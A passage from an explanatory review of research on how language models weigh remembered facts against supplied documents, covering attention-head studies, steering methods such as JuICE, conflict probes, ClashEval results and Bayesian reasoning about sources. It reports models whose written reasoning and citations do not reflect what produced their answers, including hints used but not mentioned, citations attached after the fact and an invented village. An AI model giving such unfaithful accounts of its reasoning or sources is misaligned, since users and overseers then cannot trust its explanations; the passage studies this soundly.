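Yu and colleagues applied the lens to each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B. They found some "memory heads" that consistently favoured the remembered capital and some "in-context heads" that favoured the one in the prompt. The single head whose output they reversed and weakened was a memory head. On the full set of prompts, that change raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut the share of remembered capitals from 43% to 4%.

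This head clearly affects answers about capitals, but strengthening it raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%. When the researchers made the same changes on a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so "geography head" may describe it better than "memory head".

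Jin and colleagues removed groups of heads instead of adjusting one, using a method called PH3. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. They chose the heads using capitals alone, but removing them also affected answers about other facts, sometimes less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 42% to 74% for official languages, but only from 37% to 51% for questions about countries. They concluded that memory heads and context heads are general-purpose and may have mutually exclusive roles.

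They also gave GPT-2 XL one sentence that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it. The model chose the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, and it appeared to copy that answer from the agreeing sentence instead of recalling it. Memory might cause some of the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues measured in the same way, by influencing which sentence the model copies from, but nobody has traced this in the larger models they tested.

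#### Winning by suppression

Ortu and colleagues found that a remembered answer can beat a false one in the prompt without its own score rising. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which GPT-2 small completed with the false answer 96% of the time. Two attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false answers. Both read mainly from the false word "Google" and lowered its score instead of raising Apple's. In the invented example, this would be like a fourth row that takes 2 points from London and adds none to Warsaw.

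Giving the false word five times as much weight in these two heads raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. This changed only two of the network's 33,264 attention values. Removing both heads cut the share of true answers to under 1%.

Dotsinski and colleagues found a flaw in the data. For almost half of the original prompts, GPT-2 small's top answer was not the true one even without the false statement. They corrected this, repeated the experiment and got a similar result, with a rise from 5% to 46%. They also found that more than half of the prompts were about cars or computers, and many of those product names contain the answer, such as "Honda Aviator". On nearly every other subject, the false answer still won most of the time after the same change to the two heads.

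Changing the prompt had about as much effect as changing the heads. Replacing the repeated half-sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised the share of true answers to 50% with no change to the network. Strengthening the two heads as well cut false answers from 2,171 to 175. But true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and on about 1,400 prompts the model now gave neither the true nor the false answer. We would expect this result if the heads suppress the copied word without supplying the fact.

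### One head with two roles

If a model has separate memory heads and context heads, each head should keep its role from one prompt to the next. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this on Gemma, a small open model from Google, using two kinds of conflict. The prompt contained either a single false sentence or a fluent passage supporting the same falsehood.

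Li, Chen and Tong switched off heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained only the false sentence. When the prompt included the passage, removing two of these four instead lowered the probability of the prompt's answer, by 17 and 13 percentage points, and raised that of the remembered answer by 9 and 7. They call all four "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition a head that lowers the probability of the prompt's answer is a memory head. Li, Chen and Tong describe this dual role as a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory.

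They also show mathematically how one head could come to serve both purposes. Their toy network has two layers with one head each, and has to learn two tasks. In one it recalls the answer paired with a subject, and in the other it repeats the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In a simplified version of this set-up, ordinary training produces a second-layer head that does both. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the network gives the remembered answer if

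e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

C₂ is how strongly the head reads from the subject, and C₄ is how strongly it has learned the link from that subject to its answer. C₁ is how strongly it reads from the word to be copied, and C₃ is how strongly it passes that word on. The network therefore has no separate part that chooses between memory and the prompt. If facts that appear more often in training get a larger C₄, the formula also fits the finding that models rely more on memory for well-known subjects. A two-layer network can show that this mechanism is possible, but it can't show that large models work the same way.

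#### Running the model twice

A head that changes roles is difficult to use for controlling a model's answers. Each layer works on the sum produced by the earlier layers, so changing an early head also changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently. In Gemma, switching off the head whose removal helped most raised the probability of the desired answer from 3% to 12%, and switching off the best three raised it to 24%. With the best ten switched off, it fell back to 14%, although switching off each one alone had helped.

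Li, Chen and Tong designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid this problem. It first uses a few sample questions to find about five heads that push towards the desired source, or away from it, in every kind of conflict tested. It then runs the unmodified model on the prompt and saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, it multiplies the saved outputs by a positive or negative number and adds them to the outputs of the same heads. The adjustments therefore come from a run in which no heads had been altered.

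The table shows how often two of the models gave the true, remembered answer despite a false prompt, averaged over six kinds of fact. "One run" is JuICE without the first pass.

| Model and prompt | Unchanged | PH3 | One run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, false sentence | 11.3% | 41.1% | 59.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemma, false passage | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, false sentence | 25.9% | 82.0% | 74.4% | 82.5% |
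| Llama 2 7B, false passage | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |

The two models answered 78.1% and 82.5% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, so JuICE restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Its heads were chosen using only questions about capitals, which makes this better evidence of a general mechanism than the earlier interventions provided. The results also show that a model can still hold a fact when a persuasive passage has reduced its correct answers to almost none.

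JuICE can also push a model towards the prompt's answer. On five test sets where that answer counted as correct, Gemma's average score rose from 45.0% to 66.2%, and Llama 3 8B's from 43.4% to 66.8%. Much of the gain came from prompts that ask for an unusual ending to a familiar proverb, where Gemma went from 26.5% to 74.6%. The test set closest to ordinary document use contains passages with swapped names, like those Longpre and colleagues used. On that set, Gemma reached 58.4% and Llama 3 only 35.3%.

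In each test, the researchers decided in advance which source the model should follow. JuICE does not determine whether the document is right, so applying it to follow a faulty document would make the model repeat the document's errors more reliably.

### Why a correct document may not be enough

The experiments so far used false statements. *ReDeEP* (2024) examines the errors a model makes when a search system has supplied documents, and links these errors to two internal patterns. In one, the heads that copy from the documents fail to pick up or use the relevant information. In the other, certain feed-forward layers add too much remembered information to the running sum. In the invented example, the copying heads might supply 3 points instead of 7, or the feed-forward layers might supply 9 instead of 4.

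The two faults produce the same wrong answer but need different remedies. *ReDeEP* uses both signals to detect likely errors, and a companion method, AARF, then strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers. When the true answer was already in the model's memory, the copying heads used the documents more accurately and the feed-forward layers added less than when the model made errors. So memory can compete with a document, but it may also help the model find the right sentence in it. This evidence is only a correlation, though, and questions the model can answer from memory may simply be easier.

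### When memory contradicts itself

Pham and colleagues used their contradictory biographies to study what happens when both answers come from memory. They trained four small open models on a pair of these biographies for each of 1,000 fictional people and a single biography for each of another 1,000. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same material without the contradictions.

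In GPT-2 XL, both copies grew steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy with consistent training became almost certain, while the other became less certain. The other three models showed a similar pattern near the end. Conflicts with a document show similar timing, although these models were not copying from a document.

The researchers then looked for heads that deal with contradictions in general. They selected heads that were among the strongest contributors in at least half of the cases (5 to 27 heads, depending on the model) and replaced their outputs with those from the consistent copy. This changed the answer in 5% to 52% of cases about fictional people, compared with 68% to 98% when they chose 30 heads separately for each case. The number of heads explains part of the difference, but the result suggests that different heads carry different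 facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Pham and colleagues found no evidence of universal heads for resolving conflicts, though their search was too simple to rule them out.

All of these interventions worked less well on a second set of conflicts, about real people and events. With 30 heads chosen for each case, the success rate fell to between 35% and 61%. A real person may appear in many training documents alongside many other facts, so the support for each answer is harder to isolate.

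### Detecting a conflict as it happens

If a conflict leaves a recognisable trace inside the network, software could flag it while the model is still writing. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, looked for such a trace in three open models that take both pictures and text and write out their reasoning before they answer. They built tasks in which two of three sources (the picture, the text and the model's memory) disagreed. Another language model then read about 7,500 pieces of reasoning and marked the passages where the conflict surfaced. When memory contradicted the text, the conflict surfaced in 86% to 89% of the pieces.

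The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal numbers at each token and estimates whether a conflict is active. Across models and types of conflict, it scored a random conflict token higher than a random ordinary token 93% to 99% of the time. It was less reliable at flagging individual tokens. In the detailed results, it missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Only about 4% to 7% of all tokens were in conflict, and if the figure is 5%, around four out of five flagged tokens would be false positives.

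Combining the signals over a whole piece of reasoning worked much better. In two of the models, this identified every case where memory contradicted the text. But every example in that test contained exactly one of the three types of conflict, so the method only had to identify the type, not detect whether a conflict existed.

Detecting a conflict with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose its answer. Tang and colleagues therefore also tried to change which source a model followed, and found it much easier to strengthen its existing preference than to reverse it.

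### How far this carries to large models that give advice

Contributions should add up in any transformer, because this follows from the design. The late separation of the two answers is also fairly general, since Fouilhé and colleagues saw it in four model families with up to 32 billion weights. The results for individual heads are less certain. When Dotsinski and colleagues looked for specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B, they found only one that strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to just 22%. Either more heads are involved in larger and newer models, or the logit lens misses the important ones.

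Most of the experiments on attention heads used models with fewer than ten billion weights, often ones that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude because the weights are private, though the companies that make them could.

The answers were also very short. Ortu and colleagues kept only prompts whose two possible answers were single tokens, and Dotsinski and colleagues dropped prompts where the unmodified model gave a third answer. Medical or financial advice is rarely a choice between two tokens. A model that associates a set of symptoms with pneumonia may still mention a test result that suggests another diagnosis, but give it less weight over several paragraphs. None of these methods directly measures that difference in weight, although researchers did control a model's bias through a single neuron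 in an experiment on investment advice, described later.

Memory and document also become harder to separate in longer answers. Once a model has written "Warsaw" in its reasoning, the word is part of the context, and heads that copy from the context can then support the remembered answer too. This may be one reason why models in Jeripity Venkata's test followed a false sentence less often after giving their own answer. The model can also end up treating a remembered claim as evidence for its conclusion.

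## Do a model's reasons and citations show which source it used?

People who use a model through an app can't probe its internal states. They see the answer, often with a citation or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer), and tend to assume that the answer came from the cited source or that reasoning. Researchers call a citation or reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A correct citation can still be unfaithful, because the cited page can support the answer even if the model never used it.

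### Reasoning about a contradiction

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata tested the reasoning that models write when a document contradicts them. The test used eight models and 200 PopQA questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 reasoned because the prompt told them to. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a built-in feature to reason first in a separate text, which users may not see. The other two were Gemini and Claude with that feature turned off.

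In the main condition, as in Jeripity Venkata's earlier test, the model answered first, then received a false claim in the next message. The model then had to think step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and answer again. Another condition paired the same claim with an instruction that the model rely on its own knowledge.

Taken literally, the reasoning almost always matched the choice. Among 2,263 answers that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one with reasoning that rejected the document as wrong. The wrong source was also rarely credited in the reasoning. A keyword search for reasoning that presented the document's claim as the model's own knowledge flagged 3.6% to 6.2% of these answers in seven of the models, and 15.2% in Llama. About 40% of the flags were false alarms, though the search may also have missed cases. In one real case, the false document placed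 The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, where no such village exists.

The paper's main result looks worse for the models, because their reasoning was almost as similar when their answers were opposite as when they matched. Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under the two instructions, and scored how similar the reasoning was in each pair. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions, and was 96% of the 0.817 average for pairs with the same answer. For example, one false document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude partly accepted this under one instruction and rejected it under the other, but both times it wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar.

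Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain of thought is a display of knowledge that stays the same whatever the model decides. The 96% is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it sounds. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which would identify a model's source. Most of what remained was facts about the subject, which should be the same in both texts. The instructions also differed, which justified different conclusions from the same facts. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer. It included specific facts, such as a birthplace in Norway, in the main condition and a statement that the model had no specific knowledge in the other.

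#### What confidence predicted

The confidence ratings were somewhat more informative. On obscure subjects, models gave an average rating of 2.98 when they followed the document and 4.42 when they gave the correct answer instead. Among these subjects, the degree of obscurity didn't predict which answer a model gave. Models also gave higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Models wrote the rating after their reasoning, so it may just summarize that reasoning. Gemini gave itself a 5 in 91% of its responses, so its ratings provide little information.

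Across all conditions combined, Claude's confidence ratings had almost no relation to its choices. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Claude often following documents confidently when told to use its own knowledge. But on obscure subjects, in data that included that instruction, the correlation was −0.59, meaning Claude tended to be less confident when it followed the document. A better explanation may be that the overall figure includes a condition in which models had to answer from the document alone, where their ratings measured confidence in the document.

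#### Hidden and visible reasoning

In the three models with separate reasoning, the hidden text differed more between opposite answers than the visible text did (similarity was 0.709 for hidden text and 0.787 for visible text). Almost all of this gap came from 13 pairs of Gemini's answers. There was no gap in Claude's seven pairs, and DeepSeek R1 had only three pairs.

There is much more data on misleading hints than on documents. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The models chose the hinted answer in 10,506 cases. They mentioned the hint only in their hidden reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The first share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for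 Step-3.5-Flash.

These figures come from a search for keywords, including common ones such as "source" and "pattern". Hidden reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, so it is more likely to contain them, and a model may mention a hint without relying on it. For *Lie to Me* (2026), Young had language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Someone who reads only the final reply probably misses a lot, but how much varies widely by model.

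### Citations added after the fact

A cited document can support a model's answer even if the model didn't get the answer from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The user would see the same text whether the model read the answer in that document or remembered it and then looked for a document that agreed. The researchers call the second case post-rationalization.

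To look for this behaviour, the researchers had Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights designed for RAG, answer questions from five passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a different passage and asked again. Adding a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to the end of an otherwise unhelpful passage shouldn't make the model cite it. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it was a relevant passage not cited before, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

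In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

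Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of such a passage gave rates of 79% to 90% with the copied words, but 100% without them. Three search agents that other developers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web-page questions.

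These experiments show that citations partly follow wording. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found a likely reason inside Llama 3.1 8B, where the decision to cite depends heavily on whether the same name appears in the question and the document. But a misplaced citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since Qwen may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains the words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

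### Change the passage and ask again

A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited passage. Suppose a model answers that a museum closes on Tuesdays and cites the museum's notice. If years of guidebooks in its training data also give Tuesday, the answer could have come from either source. The check needs no access to the model's weights:

1. Pick out the fact that matters, "Tuesday", and make sure that the question doesn't contain it.
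2. Replace it with a plausible alternative, such as "Thursday", everywhere in the supplied documents, including titles and tables.
3. Ask the same question in a new conversation with the same instructions.
4. See whether the model now answers "Thursday", still answers "Tuesday" or does something else.
5. As a control, reword the original notice without changing its meaning and ask again. If the answer changes here too, a change in step 4 means little.

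Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a version of this check on six open models by changing numbers, such as dates, in the retrieved passages. Among the answers that the researchers could classify, the share that kept the original number ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory still included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

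Developers often use a second model to check whether a cited passage supports the answer. In ordinary use, this check can't expose an answer from memory, because the passage agrees with it. Abbas and colleagues tested such checkers on passages in which a changed number contradicted the remembered answer. A good checker should have noticed the contradiction, but these did no better than chance at picking out answers from memory. The result also shows how easily they overlook a changed number.

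#### If the answer changes

An answer of "Thursday" shows that the model used the notice in the second run, but memory may still have played a part in the first, when both sources gave the same day. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without a passage, and in 191 of those it still gave the edited number when the passage was changed. In those 191 cases, either memory or the passage might have been enough to produce the original answer.

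#### If the answer stays the same

If the model answers "Tuesday", the edited sentence did not determine its answer. The answer probably came from memory, but the original fact may have remained elsewhere in the prompt. Abbas and colleagues at first changed only the body of each passage, not its title. In 31% to 95% of the cases they had attributed to memory, depending on the model, the original number was still visible in a title or the question. Correcting this roughly halved their rates.

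The model may also have read the new value and rejected it. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the edit moved it by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when the edit moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date hasn't necessarily ignored the passage, so the replacement should be believable.

The models gave neither number in 19% to 24% of cases. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the passage's number and the one it remembered, and wrote that the passage seemed wrong. This may be the most helpful response for a user because it reveals the conflict.

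#### Better accuracy, less use of the document

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more careful edits to scientific papers. They changed one fact, updated every mention that depended on it and reviewed the edited test papers by hand. After the edit, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights still gave its old answer to 20.1% of the questions it had answered correctly from the original paper.

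They then trained the model further by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model supervises text that the smaller one has written. Accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but the share of old answers kept after an edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. Accuracy on reworded papers rose too, so unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the increase in old answers. That increase was about 5 percentage points where the model's memory had favoured the original answer least, and about 20 points where it had favoured it most. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model had become better at reading the papers.

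### When an imperfect explanation still helps

A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need to know where it came from. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and then attaches a page that confirms it, the page is still good evidence. Abbas and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that a passage that didn't produce a claim can't confirm it. The main danger is that the model may choose a page because it agrees with the answer and leave out two others that don't, so the reader sees only one side.

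Explanations can also help an observer predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about short cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted how each model would answer similar cases, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

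gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₁ is the accuracy of the predictions with the explanation and A₀ the accuracy without it. A gain of 1 would mean that the explanation made every prediction correct. The actual gains were 11% to 37%, and explanations written by other models helped less. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The cases came with no separate documents, so these results don't show that an explanation can identify the source of an answer.

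People don't always use explanations well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they agreed with it.

| What came with the AI's answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
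| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When there were no links, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links without explanations made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though this may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

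People sometimes caught a model's error because its explanation contradicted itself. In one explanation, the model claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. When the model's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 30.3% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time if the explanation was consistent.

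Showing the evidence next to the answer may help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that did this with 208 people. Participants most often named the evidence as the most useful source of information, but they used it less when they also had a written explanation.

A model's explanation is most useful when it contains something that settles the question, such as a figure or a passage, and the reader checks it. It is less useful for a judgement that weighs many facts. For example, a model can accurately cite every test result in a patient's notes and still base its diagnosis on what usually causes such symptoms. Checking the citations would not reveal this, but changing a decisive test result and asking again might, if the diagnosis stays the same.

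## When should a model believe the document and when its memory?

Suppose a museum's notice gives the wrong closing day. If a user asks what is printed on the notice, the model should give that day, whatever it remembers. But when the user wants to know which day the museum is closed, the notice is only evidence. For questions about the world, a model should give the answer most likely to be true, given both its memory and its context. It fails to do this when it relies too much on its memory (prior bias) or on its context (context bias).

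### A worked example

Before reading anything, a model assigns an 80% probability to the maximum daily dose of a drug being 20 mg and 4% to it being 30 mg. The other 16% is spread over other doses. The model then reads a document that gives 30 mg. Documents of this type are right 95% of the time, and each wrong dose appears 1% of the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, compares two explanations for the document's figure of 30 mg. Either the dose is 30 mg and the document is right (probability 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038), or the dose is something else and the document gives 30 mg by mistake (0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096).

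P(30 mg | document) = 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.0096) ≈ 0.80

The model should switch to 30 mg because the chance of 20 mg falls to about 17%, even though the model initially assigned 20 mg a probability 20 times that of 30 mg.

Now suppose that the document gives 300 mg, a dose to which the model's memory assigns a chance of only 0.01%.

P(300 mg | document) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

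The chance of 300 mg is still below 1%, and 20 mg stays at about 79%, so the model should reject the document's figure. In both cases the document multiplies the odds of the dose it gives by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01), which makes that dose more likely than not if its probability from memory was at least about 1%.

The source's reliability matters as much as the number it gives. The last row of this table assumes a source that is right half the time and gives any particular wrong dose 10% of the time.

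| Document | Chance from memory | Odds multiplied by | Chance after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg, reliable source | 4% | 95 | 80% |
| 300 mg, reliable source | 0.01% | 95 | 0.9% |
| 30 mg, unreliable source | 4% | 5 | 17% |

A model with the same memory should therefore accept 30 mg from a drug label and doubt it in a forum post.

The calculation simplifies real cases by treating all wrong doses as equally likely misprints. An extra zero is a common slip, so a document that gives 300 mg is also some evidence for 30 mg, and the remembered dose may be wrong even if the document is too. The calculation also assumes that errors in the document and in memory are independent. Similarly, if five search results all copied one page, counting them as five pieces of evidence would make the model far too confident. Finally, the model's 80% confidence has to match how often it is right. A model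 that is right only half the time when it is "80% sure" will stick with its memory too often.

### Altered documents, from drug doses to sports records

Wu and colleagues built ClashEval to measure both errors at once. They report 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, although their counts for the six subjects add up to 1,278. For each question, they took a page with the right answer and changed that answer by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and turned a name like Bob Green into "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

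They defined three measures, where "memory" is the model's closed-book answer:

- accuracy = P(answer is right | document or memory is right)
- prior bias = P(answer is wrong | document is right and memory is wrong)
- context bias = P(answer is wrong | document is wrong and memory is right)

The table shows the results for six leading models of early 2024. The remaining answers matched neither source.

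| Model | Wrong document: kept right memory | Wrong document: adopted it | Right document: kept wrong memory | Right document: adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

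Context bias was much more common than prior bias in every model. GPT-4o followed a wrong document in 60.8% of the cases where it already knew the answer, but kept a wrong memory in only 4.1% of the cases where the document was right.

In the text of the paper, Wu and colleagues give Claude Opus a context bias of 15.7% and a prior bias of 2.1%, half the rates in the table. They don't explain the difference. The lower figures are probably shares of all conflicts, with wrong and right documents counted equally, because Opus's overall accuracy of 74.3% is also the average of 58.5% and 90.1%. To know how often Opus repeats an error that its memory could have corrected, use 31.3%. (The formulas would give a still higher figure, 41.5%, because they also count answers that match neither source.)

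Llama-3's accuracy was 50.0%, no better than always copying the document or always ignoring it.

#### Is a high context bias a mistake?

ClashEval contains far more faulty documents than a normal search would return, so these rates don't show how often models go wrong in ordinary use. A model that treats its documents as 95% reliable should accept a document's dose even if it is somewhat higher than the one the model learned in training. Doing so will make it score badly on a test in which most documents are wrong.

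The models adopted a document's answer less often as the alteration grew and the answer became less plausible. Opus did so 30% less often than GPT-4o for alterations of the same size. The models also favored the document less when their own memory was stronger. Wu and colleagues measured this using the probabilities that three of the models assigned to their closed-book answers. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the models' preference for the document fell by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

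One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It corrected itself when it saw the unaltered page. When the researchers changed the page to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, but when they changed it to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. GPT-4o rejected the absurd doses but accepted one that was 50% too high, an error a busy nurse might also miss.

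Drug doses were difficult even without alterations. GPT-4o answered 57.8% of these questions correctly from memory and 86.3% with the correct page, compared with 99.0% for names. Adding four similar pages lowered accuracy on drug doses from 86.3% to 81.9% for GPT-4o and from 82.7% to 71.9% for Opus. Across all subjects, the extra pages made both models less likely to adopt a wrong answer, but Opus also accepted correct answers less often (77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%).

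As a simple correction, Wu and colleagues also ranked the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and used whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. On the halved scale, its context bias fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but its prior bias rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

#### Newer models

Models from 2026 still often accept false claims from documents. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on university-level questions in health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then supplied an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a wrong answer. The models chose the article's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. The models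 mostly resisted the more obvious falsehoods in an older test, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a model will resist subtler errors. The study didn't test documents that correct a wrong memory, so it can't show whether the more resistant models also reject good corrections.

### When a document crowds out useful memory

By Bayes' rule, a document that is irrelevant to the question should leave the model's answer unchanged. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that such documents often stopped models from using what they knew. Their test set, EchoQA, contains only facts that the tested model had already recalled correctly. They then added documents that supported the fact, contradicted it, supplied missing information or were irrelevant to it.

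When given irrelevant documents, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50.4% of the questions it could answer from memory, despite instructions to combine the documents with its own knowledge. Instructing it to first write down its own knowledge cut this to 0.5%. The reasoning model o1 chose "unknown" for only 6.1% of such questions without that extra instruction.

Questions that needed both the document and memory caused a different problem. For example, if a document states that the fictional Z-man was born on Earth, a model must remember Earth's shape to give the shape of his home planet. On questions about invented biological species, Llama 3.1 70B answered "unknown" 23.9% of the time with no document and 62.7% of the time with a helpful but incomplete one. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which this model had answered correctly without the document but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, the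 model had relied on the document and the answer choices, and its responses even stated that it lacked the information. They suspect that post-training is responsible, because its examples usually require either the document or memory and rarely both, but they didn't test this.

The effect also appears in a newer model. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, took questions that Qwen3.5-35B could answer with no context and gave it a set of related facts with the crucial one missing. It answered only 66.2% correctly, although the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When the crucial fact was present but wrong, it answered 8.2% correctly. Adding a step in which the model first listed what it knew raised these figures to 79.1% and 67.0%.

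This complicates the usual case for RAG, because a model may answer worse after a search that finds nothing useful than it would have with no search.

### The user as a third source

People who paste in a document often add their own opinion. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. They attributed a right or wrong answer to the user, a document or both, and kept the content of the claims the same whatever the source.

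Documents influenced the models more than users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened this preference. The Llama base models followed users slightly more than documents, while the versions trained to follow instructions followed documents more. But when GPT-4o rewrote the claims to fit each question, users and documents had almost equal influence. The wording of a claim seems to matter more than whether it is attributed to a user or a document.

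In this test, the document was no more reliable than the user, so favoring either source didn't help. The models' bigger problem was telling correct claims from wrong ones. In one comparison, they accepted a correction 90% of the time when it came from a document and 87% when it came from a user. When they were right and the claim was wrong, they kept their answer only 31% of the time against a document and 41% against a user.

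Li and colleagues then trained two small models on examples with every mixture of right and wrong claims. Qwen3-8B went from keeping 18% of its right answers to keeping 67%, but its acceptance of corrections fell from 92% to 65%. Much of this change came from the model following claims less often, whether they were true or false. If a model followed true and false claims at the same rate, the two percentages would add up to no more than 100. For Qwen3-8B the sum rose from 110 to 132, so it did get better at telling true claims from false ones, though by less than the jump from 18% to 67% suggests.

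### The same conflict in different tasks

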